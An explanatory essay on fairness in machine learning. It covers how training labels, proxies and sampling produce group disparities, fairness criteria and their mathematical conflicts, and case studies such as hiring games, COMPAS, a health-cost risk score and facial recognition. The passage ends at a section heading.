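# Fairness in Training Data and Human Labelling, and the Limits of Correcting Outputs Afterwards

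## How data and labels shape a model's treatment of different groups

Many organisations use machine learning to judge which job applicants a recruiter should call, who should get a loan, and which defendants may wait for trial at home. The usual tool is a *classifier*, a model that sorts cases into categories such as "recommend" and "do not recommend". A training program works out the model's rules from past examples, each containing facts about a person and a *label*, the answer that the model learns to reproduce. Fairness researchers study how such a model comes to treat one group worse than another when the groups differ in a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as race, sex or age that should not put anyone at a disadvantage. Much of the unequal treatment comes from the examples, because people chose whom to include and which labels to attach.

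*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million job applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier on game results, using at least 50 people who already do the job as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The classifier scores every applicant between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. About 42% of applications don't get a recommendation, and recruiters are unlikely to look at these again because the average position attracts 2,404 applications.

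The games contain no overt information about race. To test whether race still mattered, Bommasani and colleagues applied the "four-fifths rule" of US employment regulators, which flags a selection process when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most-selected group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all jobs combined, pymetrics passes easily, recommending 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But among positions with enough data to test individually, 10.6% failed the rule for Black applicants, and those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants the figures were 5.3% and 15%. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance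 jobs, a difference that disappears when the two are averaged.

The vendor had not ignored the problem. It aims to remove such gaps from each model it builds, and an earlier outside study, which pymetrics funded, found that the seven models it inspected had constraints against them in training. The new study does not establish which step let the gaps through. It also has no measure of how well the rejected applicants would have done the work. (The rule itself is now on weak legal ground in the United States: in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The ratio remains usable as a measurement.)

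### From examples to a decision

To build a loan model, a lender might collect records of 1,000 past borrowers. Each record holds *features*, such as income, occupation and existing debt, and a *label* for whether the borrower repaid. The builders might use 600 records for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model, and 300 for a final test. Training starts from a formula with adjustable numbers. The program computes a score for each borrower, compares it with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeats. A new applicant has no label yet, so the finished formula uses the applicant's features to compute a score, which is roughly the estimated probability that the applicant will repay.

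Someone has to set a cutoff to turn a score into a decision, and the right cutoff depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If a default costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns, lending pays only when the probability of repayment, p, satisfies p > 6(1 − p), which puts the cutoff at about 86%. If both mistakes cost the same, the cutoff drops to 50%. This calculation includes only the lender's costs. It leaves out the harm to applicants who are refused but would have repaid, unless someone adds it.

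### Where people make choices

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) sorts the harms of machine learning by the stage at which they enter, and uses two invented cases to show why the stage matters. In the first, a medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks, but it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. In the second, her co-worker builds a model to pick lab technicians from their résumés, using human assessors' ratings as labels. It marks few women as suitable, and adding many more records of women changes nothing. More records helped the heart-attack model because it had lacked examples, but the hiring model already had plenty, and the labels on its new records were still the assessors' opinions.

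The choice of which outcome to predict shapes everything after it. Databases don't directly record who is a "good employee" or "creditworthy", so someone picks a recorded quantity to stand in for it. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, treats this as the most delicate measurement because distortion in the outcome is certain to pass into the predictions, while distortion in a feature may not. The positive label at pymetrics amounts to "currently does this job here", which records whom the employer hired and kept, and only indirectly who works well. Suresh and Guttag call faults of this kind *measurement bias*, and they can be hard to spot. For example, if a factory judges workers by counted errors and watches one site more closely, that site will show more errors for the same quality of work.

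*Representation bias* arises when a sample underrepresents part of the population. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, came from the United States and about 1% from China, and classifiers trained on it did worse on pictures of, for instance, bridegrooms from Pakistan or India. A sample can also cause harm when it matches the world exactly, which Suresh and Guttag call *historical bias*. For example, a language model that associates "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men may accurately reflect past employment.

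Labels often come from people's judgement, so they can reflect people's biases. For example, students' choice of words can reveal their background, and some graders give lower marks to students from certain backgrounds. An automatic essay grader trained on those marks will tend to do the same.

Training can also introduce bias. *Aggregation bias* comes from fitting one rule to groups for whom the same feature means different things. For example, an unusual name is some evidence of a fake account where most people share a small stock of names, but not where unusual names are normal. *Learning bias* comes from what the builders optimise. Shrinking a model to save memory, for instance, tends to reduce accuracy on the rarest kinds of example. Testing may then miss these problems (*evaluation bias*). Women with dark skin made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common sets of test faces, so commercial face-analysis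 products could fail badly on them and still get good overall results.

The cutoff and the person who acts on the result also affect how groups are treated. Courts obtained risk scores to predict future crime, then used them to help set the length of sentences. Suresh and Guttag classify this as *deployment bias*, along with reviewers trusting a score too much. Decisions also affect later training data. An applicant rejected by the pymetrics model will probably never work for that employer, and so cannot serve as a positive example for the next version.

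### Measuring how two groups fare

Suppose a lender's model scores 100 people from each of two groups. It gives each person a score of either 80% or 20%, and the lender approves anyone above 60%. "Positive" means that the person would repay. Real lenders never learn whether the people they refuse would have repaid, but in this example we know who would repay among all 200.

| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
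|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Group B | 16 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that is positive: 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The *true positive rate* is the share of real positives that the model marks positive, 40 of 50 in group A and 16 of 20 in group B, so 80% in both. The *false positive rate* is the share of real negatives that it marks positive, 10 of 50 and 16 of 80, so 20% in both. Four common criteria of fairness compare such numbers across groups:

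- *Demographic parity* asks for positive decisions at the same rate. The table fails it, with 50% of group A approved and 32% of group B. The ratio, 0.64, would fail the four-fifths rule as well.
- *Equal opportunity* asks for the same true positive rate. The table meets it.
- *Equalized odds* asks for the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The table meets this too.
- *Calibration* asks that a score mean what it states in every group: among people with a score of 80%, about 80% should turn out positive. In group A, 40 of the 50 high scorers repay (80%) and 10 of the 50 low scorers (20%), exactly as stated. In group B only 16 of 32 high scorers repay (50%), and 4 of 68 low scorers (6%).

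Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds because they thought demographic parity was a poor test of fairness. A lender could satisfy parity by choosing applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Even a flawless model would also violate parity when base rates differ, since here it would approve 50 people from group A and 20 from group B. Both objections are sound, but they depend on the labels being correct. Parity has the advantage of not using labels. Bommasani and colleagues could therefore compute a selection ratio for pymetrics, but they could not have computed a true positive rate, because nobody knows which rejected applicants were real positives.

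### Why the criteria conflict

The model in the table satisfies equalized odds but fails calibration in group B. Two possible repairs would each make the error rates unequal. The lender could correct group B's scores to 50% and 6%. Both are below the cutoff, so it would approve nobody from group B, and the true positive rate would be 80% in group A and zero in group B. Alternatively, the lender could make the 80% score accurate by using a model that separates good from bad risks much better in group B. It would then approve 4 defaulters instead of 16 alongside the 16 borrowers who repay, but group B's false positive rate would fall to 5%, against 20% in group A.

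This is no accident of the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a formula that ties the quantities together. Write p for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for the share of positive decisions that prove right:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Calibration of a two-valued score requires equal positive predictive values, so an imperfect model with such a score cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups whose base rates differ.

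Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that the company Northpointe sells to American courts to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was right equally often for both groups. Both statements were correct. In the data, which came from one Florida county, the recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. With those rates and equal PPV and TPR, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Their true positive rate was also higher in the data, which widens the gap further.

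Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the general result for scores with any number of values. Besides calibration, they require that real positives have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that real negatives have the same average score, y. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal its base rate, p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, and hence p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal unless x = 1 and y = 0, which means the model is never wrong. In the table, x is 68% and y is 32% in both groups, so p/(1 − p) must equal 1, which requires a base rate of 50%.

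Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Replacing the model with a human judge doesn't remove this limit, because the proof applies regardless of how the scores are produced.

Someone therefore has to choose between calibration and equal error rates. According to *Classification*, a later chapter of the same textbook, ordinary training tends to produce calibration by default, provided the features let the model tell the groups apart. Equalising the error rates takes a deliberate step, such as setting a different cutoff for each group, and can leave the model less accurate for some people than it could have been. The argument for doing it anyway is that errors harm people, and unequal rates often concentrate that harm on groups that were already badly off. The mathematics cannot settle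 this choice, and it also takes the base rates as given. In practice, those rates come from recorded labels, which may be wrong more often for one group (*label bias*), and from a sample that may misrepresent the people the model will be used to assess (*selection bias*).

### Why deleting the protected attribute does not remove its influence

Deleting race or sex from the training records, which researchers call *fairness through unawareness*, fails to prevent discrimination when other features, called *proxies*, reveal the deleted information. Developers also have a legal motive for deleting it, since openly using race in a model exposes them to a charge of direct discrimination. Sometimes one proxy is enough to undo the deletion. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose loan records contain nothing about skin colour,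 but whose system learns that people from a certain postal code tend to default. If most residents there belong to one ethnic group, a system that rejects applicants from that postal code will mostly be rejecting members of that group.

Sets of features that reveal the attribute only in combination, which *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls complex proxies, are more awkward. *Classification* gives the example of browsing history. A visit to Pinterest is slightly more common among women in the United States and on its own is almost no evidence of a visitor's sex, but many such weak signals together are strong evidence. If the averages of two equal-sized groups differ by just 0.2 standard deviations on each of a set of independent, normally distributed features, one feature identifies a person's group correctly 54% of the time, 100 features do so 84% of the time, and 400 features 98%.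 Real features carry overlapping information, so accuracy climbs more slowly, but a browsing history can contain thousands of entries.

A model can learn to treat groups differently without anyone intending it. If the labels differ between groups, any combination of features that tracks the group also helps to predict the labels, and training keeps whatever reduces the mismatch between predictions and labels. If the protected attribute is removed, the model can still learn a combination of other features that is a close substitute for it.

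Many proxies are also relevant to the decision, so deleting them as well loses useful information about every applicant. The age at which someone started programming, for example, correlates with sex, as *Introduction* points out, but it also bears on how well the person programs. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) nevertheless notes that policymakers may come to expect builders to delete strong proxies.

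Unawareness works in a narrow sense when a small, hand-picked set of features contains no good proxy, but it can still do harm. Some medical treatments legitimately depend on race because it correlates with an underlying cause, and a model that cannot detect group membership will generally not be calibrated within each group. Deleting the group attribute also makes unfairness harder to find, because computing any rate from the table above requires knowing each person's group. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not stated their race, and the analysis excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect their figures to understate the disparity.

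## Deciding what the data should measure: objectivity and fairness

When builders choose the recorded quantity that a model will predict, it is tempting to pick whatever looks most objective, such as a sum of money, an arrest or a test result. But people mean at least four different things when they call data objective, and data can qualify in any of these senses and still treat a group unfairly:

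- *Recorded by a uniform procedure.* Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe how Britain's Universal Credit benefits system worked out a claimant's monthly income. It added up the wages paid during a one-month window that began when the person claimed. Every claimant got the same treatment, but someone who received £1,000 on March 30 and £1,000 on April 29 could have both paydays in one window. The system then took their monthly wage to be £2,000 and paid them too little.
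- *Agreed on by observers.* Any two clerks who read the same police register will agree on who was arrested in the past two years. Yet police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for minor ones such as drug use, as Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*.
- *Faithful to events.* A hospital's bills can be correct to the dollar. Patients who have trouble getting to a doctor will still have small bills, however ill they are.
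- *Free of value judgements.* A person's standing height is nobody's opinion. If a kitchen fitter sets the height of a worktop by it, a wheelchair user may not be able to reach the worktop.

A measurement can also be objective in one of these senses but not in another. A pulse oximeter, the fingertip clip that estimates blood oxygen, follows the same procedure on everyone, and two nurses will read the same number off it. But according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, it misses low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

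Subjective data, on the other hand, can be fair. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each applicant from 4 to 20 after reading their essays, transcripts and letters. Those scores are judgements, but men scored on average 0.17 points higher than women with similar qualifications, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. This is evidence about sex only, and the same admissions office helped to decide what counted as a qualification. Pain is more purely subjective, since only the patient can report it. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses a model that Pierson and colleagues built to reduce health disparities in the diagnosis of pain. They trained it on patients' own reports of knee pain instead of doctors'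 gradings of the X-rays.

The other two combinations are the ones people expect. The assessors' ratings in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example were subjective and unfair to women, and a height measurement used to size someone's safety harness is objective and fair. The harness and the worktop use the same height measurement. Objectivity depends on how someone made a record, while fairness also depends on how someone uses it.

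### The trait and its measurement

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish three descriptions of the same people. The *construct space* describes them by the traits that ought to determine the decision, the *observed space* by the available measurements, and the *decision space* by the outcomes they get. A college might care about grit, meaning persistence towards a goal, but have only the result of a survey about grit. An employer who wants to know how well applicants understand a job may know only their years of experience.

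A decision rule is fair, in this scheme, if people who are similar in the trait get similar decisions. Write d(x, y) for how far apart two people are in the trait and D(x, y) for how far apart their decisions are. The rule is fair if D(x, y) ≤ ε′ whenever d(x, y) ≤ ε, for two small tolerances ε and ε′. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe d. Builders have to assume something about the trait, and Friedler and colleagues found two rival assumptions behind most of the methods they reviewed:

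- *What you see is what you get*: the record shows people as they are. The distance between any two people in the measurements differs from their distance in the trait by at most a small error.
- *We're all equal*: groups are alike underneath. The trait has almost the same distribution in every group, so any large gap between groups in the measurements comes from the measuring.

Suppose a college admits anyone who scores at least 60 on a test. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, but the average is 60 in group A and 50 in group B. Half of group A gets in, and 16% of group B. If the test measures ability correctly, this cutoff treats equally able people alike. Lowering group B's cutoff to 50 would admit half of each group, but the college would then turn away some members of group A who are more able than some it admits from group B. If instead the groups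 are equally able and the test takes 10 points off everyone in group B, the lower cutoff exactly corrects the error, and under the single cutoff members of group B need an ability of 70 to get in. The scores are the same in both cases, so the college can't tell from them which case it is in.

The gap can also have both causes. If 5 of the 10 points are a real difference and 5 are a fault of the test, applicants from group B need an ability of 65 under a single cutoff and 55 under equal admission rates, compared with the 60 required of group A.

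Friedler and colleagues proved a general version of this conflict. If the record shows people as they are, a method that gives similar decisions to people with similar measurements is fair, and a method that equalises groups is unfair. If the measurements push groups apart and the groups are really alike, equalising them prevents discrimination, while treating similar measurements similarly passes the distortion on to the decisions. No method works under both assumptions. (There is a further snag for yes-or-no decisions: somewhere two nearly identical people will fall on opposite sides of the line, so even accurate measurements can't make such a rule fair in the strict sense.)

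Demographic parity and the four-fifths rule make most sense if groups have similar underlying traits. Equal opportunity, when computed from recorded labels, requires those labels to describe people accurately.

The assumption that groups are alike can also be a moral one. Someone may accept that applicants from poor neighbourhoods are less prepared on average and still think the college should ignore the difference because the applicants didn't cause it. The mathematics is the same for both versions of the assumption, but a better test could refute only the factual one. The moral version depends on whether the college means to reward achievement at 18, potential at birth, or what someone would have achieved in a different school.

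### Testing whether a measurement fits the trait

The factual version is open to evidence from outside the scores. Social scientists have long had methods for asking whether a measurement captures the trait it is supposed to capture, and Jacobs and Wallach brought them to the study of fairness in computing. They begin with height. If h is a person's height and ĥ is one reading from a ruler, then

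ĥ = h + error

A measurement has a *statistical bias* if its errors don't average out to zero over many readings. A good ruler's errors do average out, but heights on dating websites are biased because both men and women exaggerate, and collecting more profiles won't remove this bias. Men exaggerate more often and by more, so the bias also differs by sex.

A different problem, which Suresh and Guttag call historical bias, arises when data accurately record an unjust world. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, point out that discriminatory employers can make it harder for a person with a disability to repay a loan. If that person defaults, the recorded label is true, and more careful measurement wouldn't change it. A lender could satisfy the equal opportunity criterion and never notice the injustice. Better data can't settle whether the lender should act on the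 label, because that depends on what lenders owe people.

The same record can raise either problem, depending on the trait it is used to measure. Arrest data may record arrests accurately but still be a statistically biased measure of crime. COMPAS, the risk score for defendants, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so it includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that never led to an arrest.

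A measurement should first of all be *reliable*, giving about the same result when someone repeats it on something that hasn't changed. Many American school districts rate teachers with "value-added" models, which infer a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. One such model gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. *Validity*, the question of whether the measurement is right, has seven aspects in Jacobs and Wallach's account:

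| Aspect of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A jump from 6 to 96 in a year does not |
| Content | Does the measurement cover the trait, and only the trait? | Income leaves out the wealth of a rich artist who earns little |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measurements of the trait? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
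| Discriminant | Are its links with other traits as strong as they should be? | A measure of social status in the US that had no correlation with race would be suspect |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that are not part of it? | Taller people generally weigh more |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what researchers expect of the trait? | Low income goes with poor health, but not among students from wealthy families |
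| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Teachers teach to the test |

Agreement between measurements is good evidence that they are accurate only if they don't share a fault. COMPAS scores would probably correlate well with other scores built on arrests, but all of them would be wrong in the same direction. The usual final test on held-back records has the same weakness, since a model can easily pass it when the labels measure the wrong thing.

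### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and more appointments. Places are scarce, so many systems use a commercial risk score to find suitable patients. Such tools score roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used tool's inputs, its scores and the label it was meant to predict, along with the medical records of the patients it had scored at a large academic hospital. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

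The tool uses one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next year. Its inputs include diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital's program automatically selected patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the patients would benefit.

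The score was close to calibrated for both groups as a prediction of spending. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But the score was a poor measure of illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood pressure readings and blood tests confirmed the difference, showing more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia in Black patients than in white patients with the same score.

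Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost was bound to underrate how ill Black patients were. All of these patients had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport or time off work, and Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients trust doctors less and that doctors treat them differently. The shortfall appears only in a comparison of equally ill people. Black patients in the sample cost more overall ($8,442 a year, against $7,540 for white patients) because they were sicker.

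To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a selection without the disparity. They replaced white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real score could not be expected to match this, because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have.

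To test the effect of changing the label, they trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, on two-thirds of the data. The table shows results for patients in the remaining third who scored at or above the 97th percentile on each model. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label the model learned | Share of all costs captured | Share of active chronic conditions captured | Black share of the group |
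|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each label is a defensible choice and each model predicts all the outcomes reasonably well, yet the Black share nearly doubles between the top row and the bottom one. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process, cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

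The new labels count only the chronic conditions that someone has diagnosed and recorded, so they probably miss more conditions in patients who see doctors less often. Health systems also assume that the sickest patients benefit most from these programs, and measuring sickness better does not test that assumption.

### Past decisions as labels

Unlike the hospital, a university or employer often has no other outcomes to use, because it can see later performance only for the people it admitted or hired. Developers therefore often use past decisions or ratings instead.

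Isley and colleagues measured how much of the decision-makers' bias a model inherits from such labels. They treated the admissions officers' scores as the true labels and made biased copies to serve as the recorded labels. To make the copies, they raised each man's score by a random amount averaging b points and lowered each woman's by a similar amount, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5. Most of the original scores lay between 10 and 17, so the largest biases are severe. They then turned each application into an *embedding*, a list of about 1,000 numbers that a language model computes from the text, and trained models to predict the biased scores without using the field for sex.

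Their test of bias resembles the experiments in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. A language model wrote a male and a female version of each application, changing the name, pronouns, titles and details such as membership of a fraternity. The model's bias is the average score of the male versions minus the average score of the female versions. If the unfair bonus depends only on sex, and the model predicts the labels as well as its inputs allow, then

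bias with biased labels = bias with true labels + 2b × S

Here 2b is the gap the researchers added between men and women. S is the average increase in the probability that the applicant is a man, given the model's inputs, when the female version is replaced with the male one. If the inputs contain no information about sex, S is zero and the model inherits none of the added bias. For the embeddings S was 0.91, so the model inherited nearly all of it.

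The remaining term, the bias with true labels, was −0.64 points (give or take 0.56), a slight advantage for women. This looks odd because the labels were supposed to be fair. Isley and colleagues suggest that embeddings miss some relevant qualities that are more common among women, so the model uses signs of being a woman as a proxy for them. With b at 2.5, the formula gives a total of about 3.9 points in men's favour. If the program had admitted the model's top 20%, it would have admitted almost no women, and the class would also have had lower true scores.

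Three common repairs did not work well. Replacing gendered words with neutral ones before computing the embedding left enough other clues for a model to tell a random man from a random woman 81% of the time, compared with 99.6% before. Removing everything correlated with sex pushes the admitted class towards the same mix of men and women as the applicant pool, which penalises whichever group is better qualified. Averaging the scores of the male and female versions removes the measured bias by construction, but it also removed the slight advantage for women, which had reflected real qualifications, so fewer women got in.

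The researchers' solution was to choose the inputs by hand. With the admissions staff, they drew up a *rubric* of 396 features that officers consider relevant, covering things like coursework, work experience and referees' comments, and had language models score every application on each one. These *rubric embeddings* revealed little about applicants' sex (62% on the same test, where guessing gets 50%). Models trained on them showed almost no bias at any value of b and selected the classes with the best balance of men and women and the highest true scores.

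Models with access to the ordinary embeddings predicted the biased labels better than the rubric models did, but predicted the true labels worse. A developer who chose between them by test scores on the biased labels would therefore have rejected the models that were more accurate on the true labels. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) had already shown that extra inputs can reduce accuracy on the true label when the recorded label is biased.

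The experiment somewhat overstates how well the rubric works. The office that produced the scores also helped to write the rubric, so the rubric contains nearly everything that went into them. Experts elsewhere may be less able to say what they look for. The added bias was also easy for the method to remove, because it was a flat bonus for being a man. When Isley and colleagues instead rewarded degrees in economics, business and engineering, which mostly men held, the rubric models still treated the male and female versions alike. But the quality of the admitted class fell as the bonus grew, because the rubric includes degree subject and the method does not remove prejudice that works through a legitimate qualification.

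### Accurate prediction, or no neutral record

Researchers disagree about how much of this is a prediction problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel want developers to estimate each person's risk as accurately as they can, then treat people with similar risks alike, usually with one cutoff for everyone. They would let the model use protected attributes where this improves accuracy. For example, women are less likely to commit a violent crime in the future than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, also argue that a preference for fairness should not change the prediction, though it may change how people use it, for instance by setting different cutoffs for different groups. In their college admissions data, including variables such as race could improve both equity and efficiency.

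A later paper, *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019), explains how this can happen. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race, only a model that includes race can detect that those students do better at college than their letters suggested, and adjust for it. This works because the bias is in an input and the college grades provide an independent check. It would fail if the grades were biased in the same way as the letters.

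The opposing view, that no record is neutral, has its roots in feminist writing on science from the 1980s and 1990s. Donna Haraway argued that all knowledge comes from some particular position, and that claims to see from nowhere hide that position. Sandra Harding called for a "strong objectivity" in which researchers examine their own assumptions as critically as their evidence, starting from the lives of people whom the dominant view overlooks. Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's *Data Feminism* (2020) applied such ideas to datasets. Jacobs and Wallach come from quantitative social science but reach a similar position. They criticise Northpointe for calling COMPAS an "objective method", because any such measurement depends on assumptions, and the word "objective" hides the values in those assumptions.

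The health-cost case counts against a simple version of either view. The tool predicted cost well, and a single cutoff treated equal scores alike, so following the advice about accuracy to the letter would have left the disparity in place. Corbett-Davies and Goel do warn that developers must choose the target carefully, and Kleinberg and colleagues call it naive to equate "algorithmic" with "objective". But the repair was to predict a better target more accurately, with no fairness constraint added. And if all records were equally suspect, nobody could have shown that cost was a worse label than chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues showed this partly with blood tests, which are about as objective as medical data get. Harding's version is less open to this objection, since she wanted more scrutiny of evidence and never claimed that all evidence was equally good.

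Arrest data pose a harder problem for those who put accuracy first, because undetected crime has no equivalent of a blood test. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that there is no easy solution. They suggest predicting arrests for violent offences. Researchers believe these arrests are less distorted, but this is difficult to check. In admissions, people with perfect information about applicants would still disagree about how much leadership or public service should count.

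The advice to predict accurately and handle fairness in the decision therefore seems right once the label is defensible, but it does little to help anyone choose one. The critics are right that choosing the label involves values, but someone still has to choose, and some choices are demonstrably worse than others.

### A procedure for comparing candidate outcomes

The studies above suggest a way to make the choice before building the final model:

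1. Write down the trait and the purpose of the decision in ordinary words, and ask people whom the decision will affect whether they agree. "Patients who would benefit from extra nursing" is a trait. "High-cost patients" is already a measurement.
2. List every recorded outcome that could stand in for the trait, including any that would cost money to collect. For each, work out what has to happen before an entry exists. A medical bill requires a visit to a doctor, and an arrest requires a police officer.
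3. Find at least one check that comes from a different process, as blood tests do for bills. Another outcome with the same origin won't do.
4. Train one model per candidate, with the same people, inputs and method. This can start small. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a tool, AEquity, for choosing between the three health outcomes with a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.
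5. Test every model against every candidate outcome, and compare whom each one selects. In the health study, moving from total cost to chronic conditions lost 4.4 percentage points of the costs captured and gained 4.3 points of the illness.
6. Compare groups at equal scores on the independent check. If one group is sicker, abler or safer than another at the same score, the label underrates or overrates that group.
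7. Record the choice, the reasons for it and the assumption about groups that it depends on. Someone who later wants to correct the model's outputs will need to know whether to trust the labels.

Sometimes no candidate passes, or no independent check exists. The organisation can then pay for better labels, ask experts for a rubric, or choose not to automate the decision.

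## Choosing whose records go into the training data

After choosing an outcome, builders need records to train on, and these can misrepresent the people on whom the model will be used. Suresh and Guttag describe three ways this happens. Builders may draw on the wrong population, since data from Boston may not represent people in Indianapolis, or even people in Boston 30 years later. They may sample a population perfectly but still have few records of a small group within it. For example, if 5% of adults aged 18 to 40 are pregnant, a model for that age range has few records of pregnant people to learn from. Or they may sample unevenly, as when a model of an infectious disease is meant for all adults but doctors tested only those who seemed seriously ill.

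More records of the same kind would help with pregnancy but not with the disease, because the new records would leave out the same people. The harm is worse when the reasons for leaving people out differ between groups. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 people are infected in both group A and group B. In group A, doctors test 80 of the infected people and 160 healthy ones. In group B, where people find it harder to see a doctor, they test 40 infected people and 20 healthy ones. The infection rate in the records is 33% for group A and 67% for group B, so a model trained on them will learn that the disease is twice as common in group B, even though every label is correct.

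### Too few members of a group

The best-known study of underrepresented faces is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The usual test collections contained few dark-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and classified each by skin type. All three companies then released new versions, which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table shows the share of faces each product got wrong.

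| Product | Lighter-skinned men, first test | Darker-skinned women, first test | Darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two products that the first study had not covered. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, so the improvement had not spread to companies that nobody had publicly named. Neither test could prove that a shortage of faces in training caused the errors, because the companies did not publish their training data.

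Face recognition, the separate task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person, provides better evidence about training data. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that many of them wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. The institute thought more diverse training data might explain this, but it had not tested the idea.

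The problem has persisted since 2018. In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the facial recognition software that police use to search their national database. At one setting, a search for someone who was not in the database returned a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

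### Outcomes known only for people who were accepted

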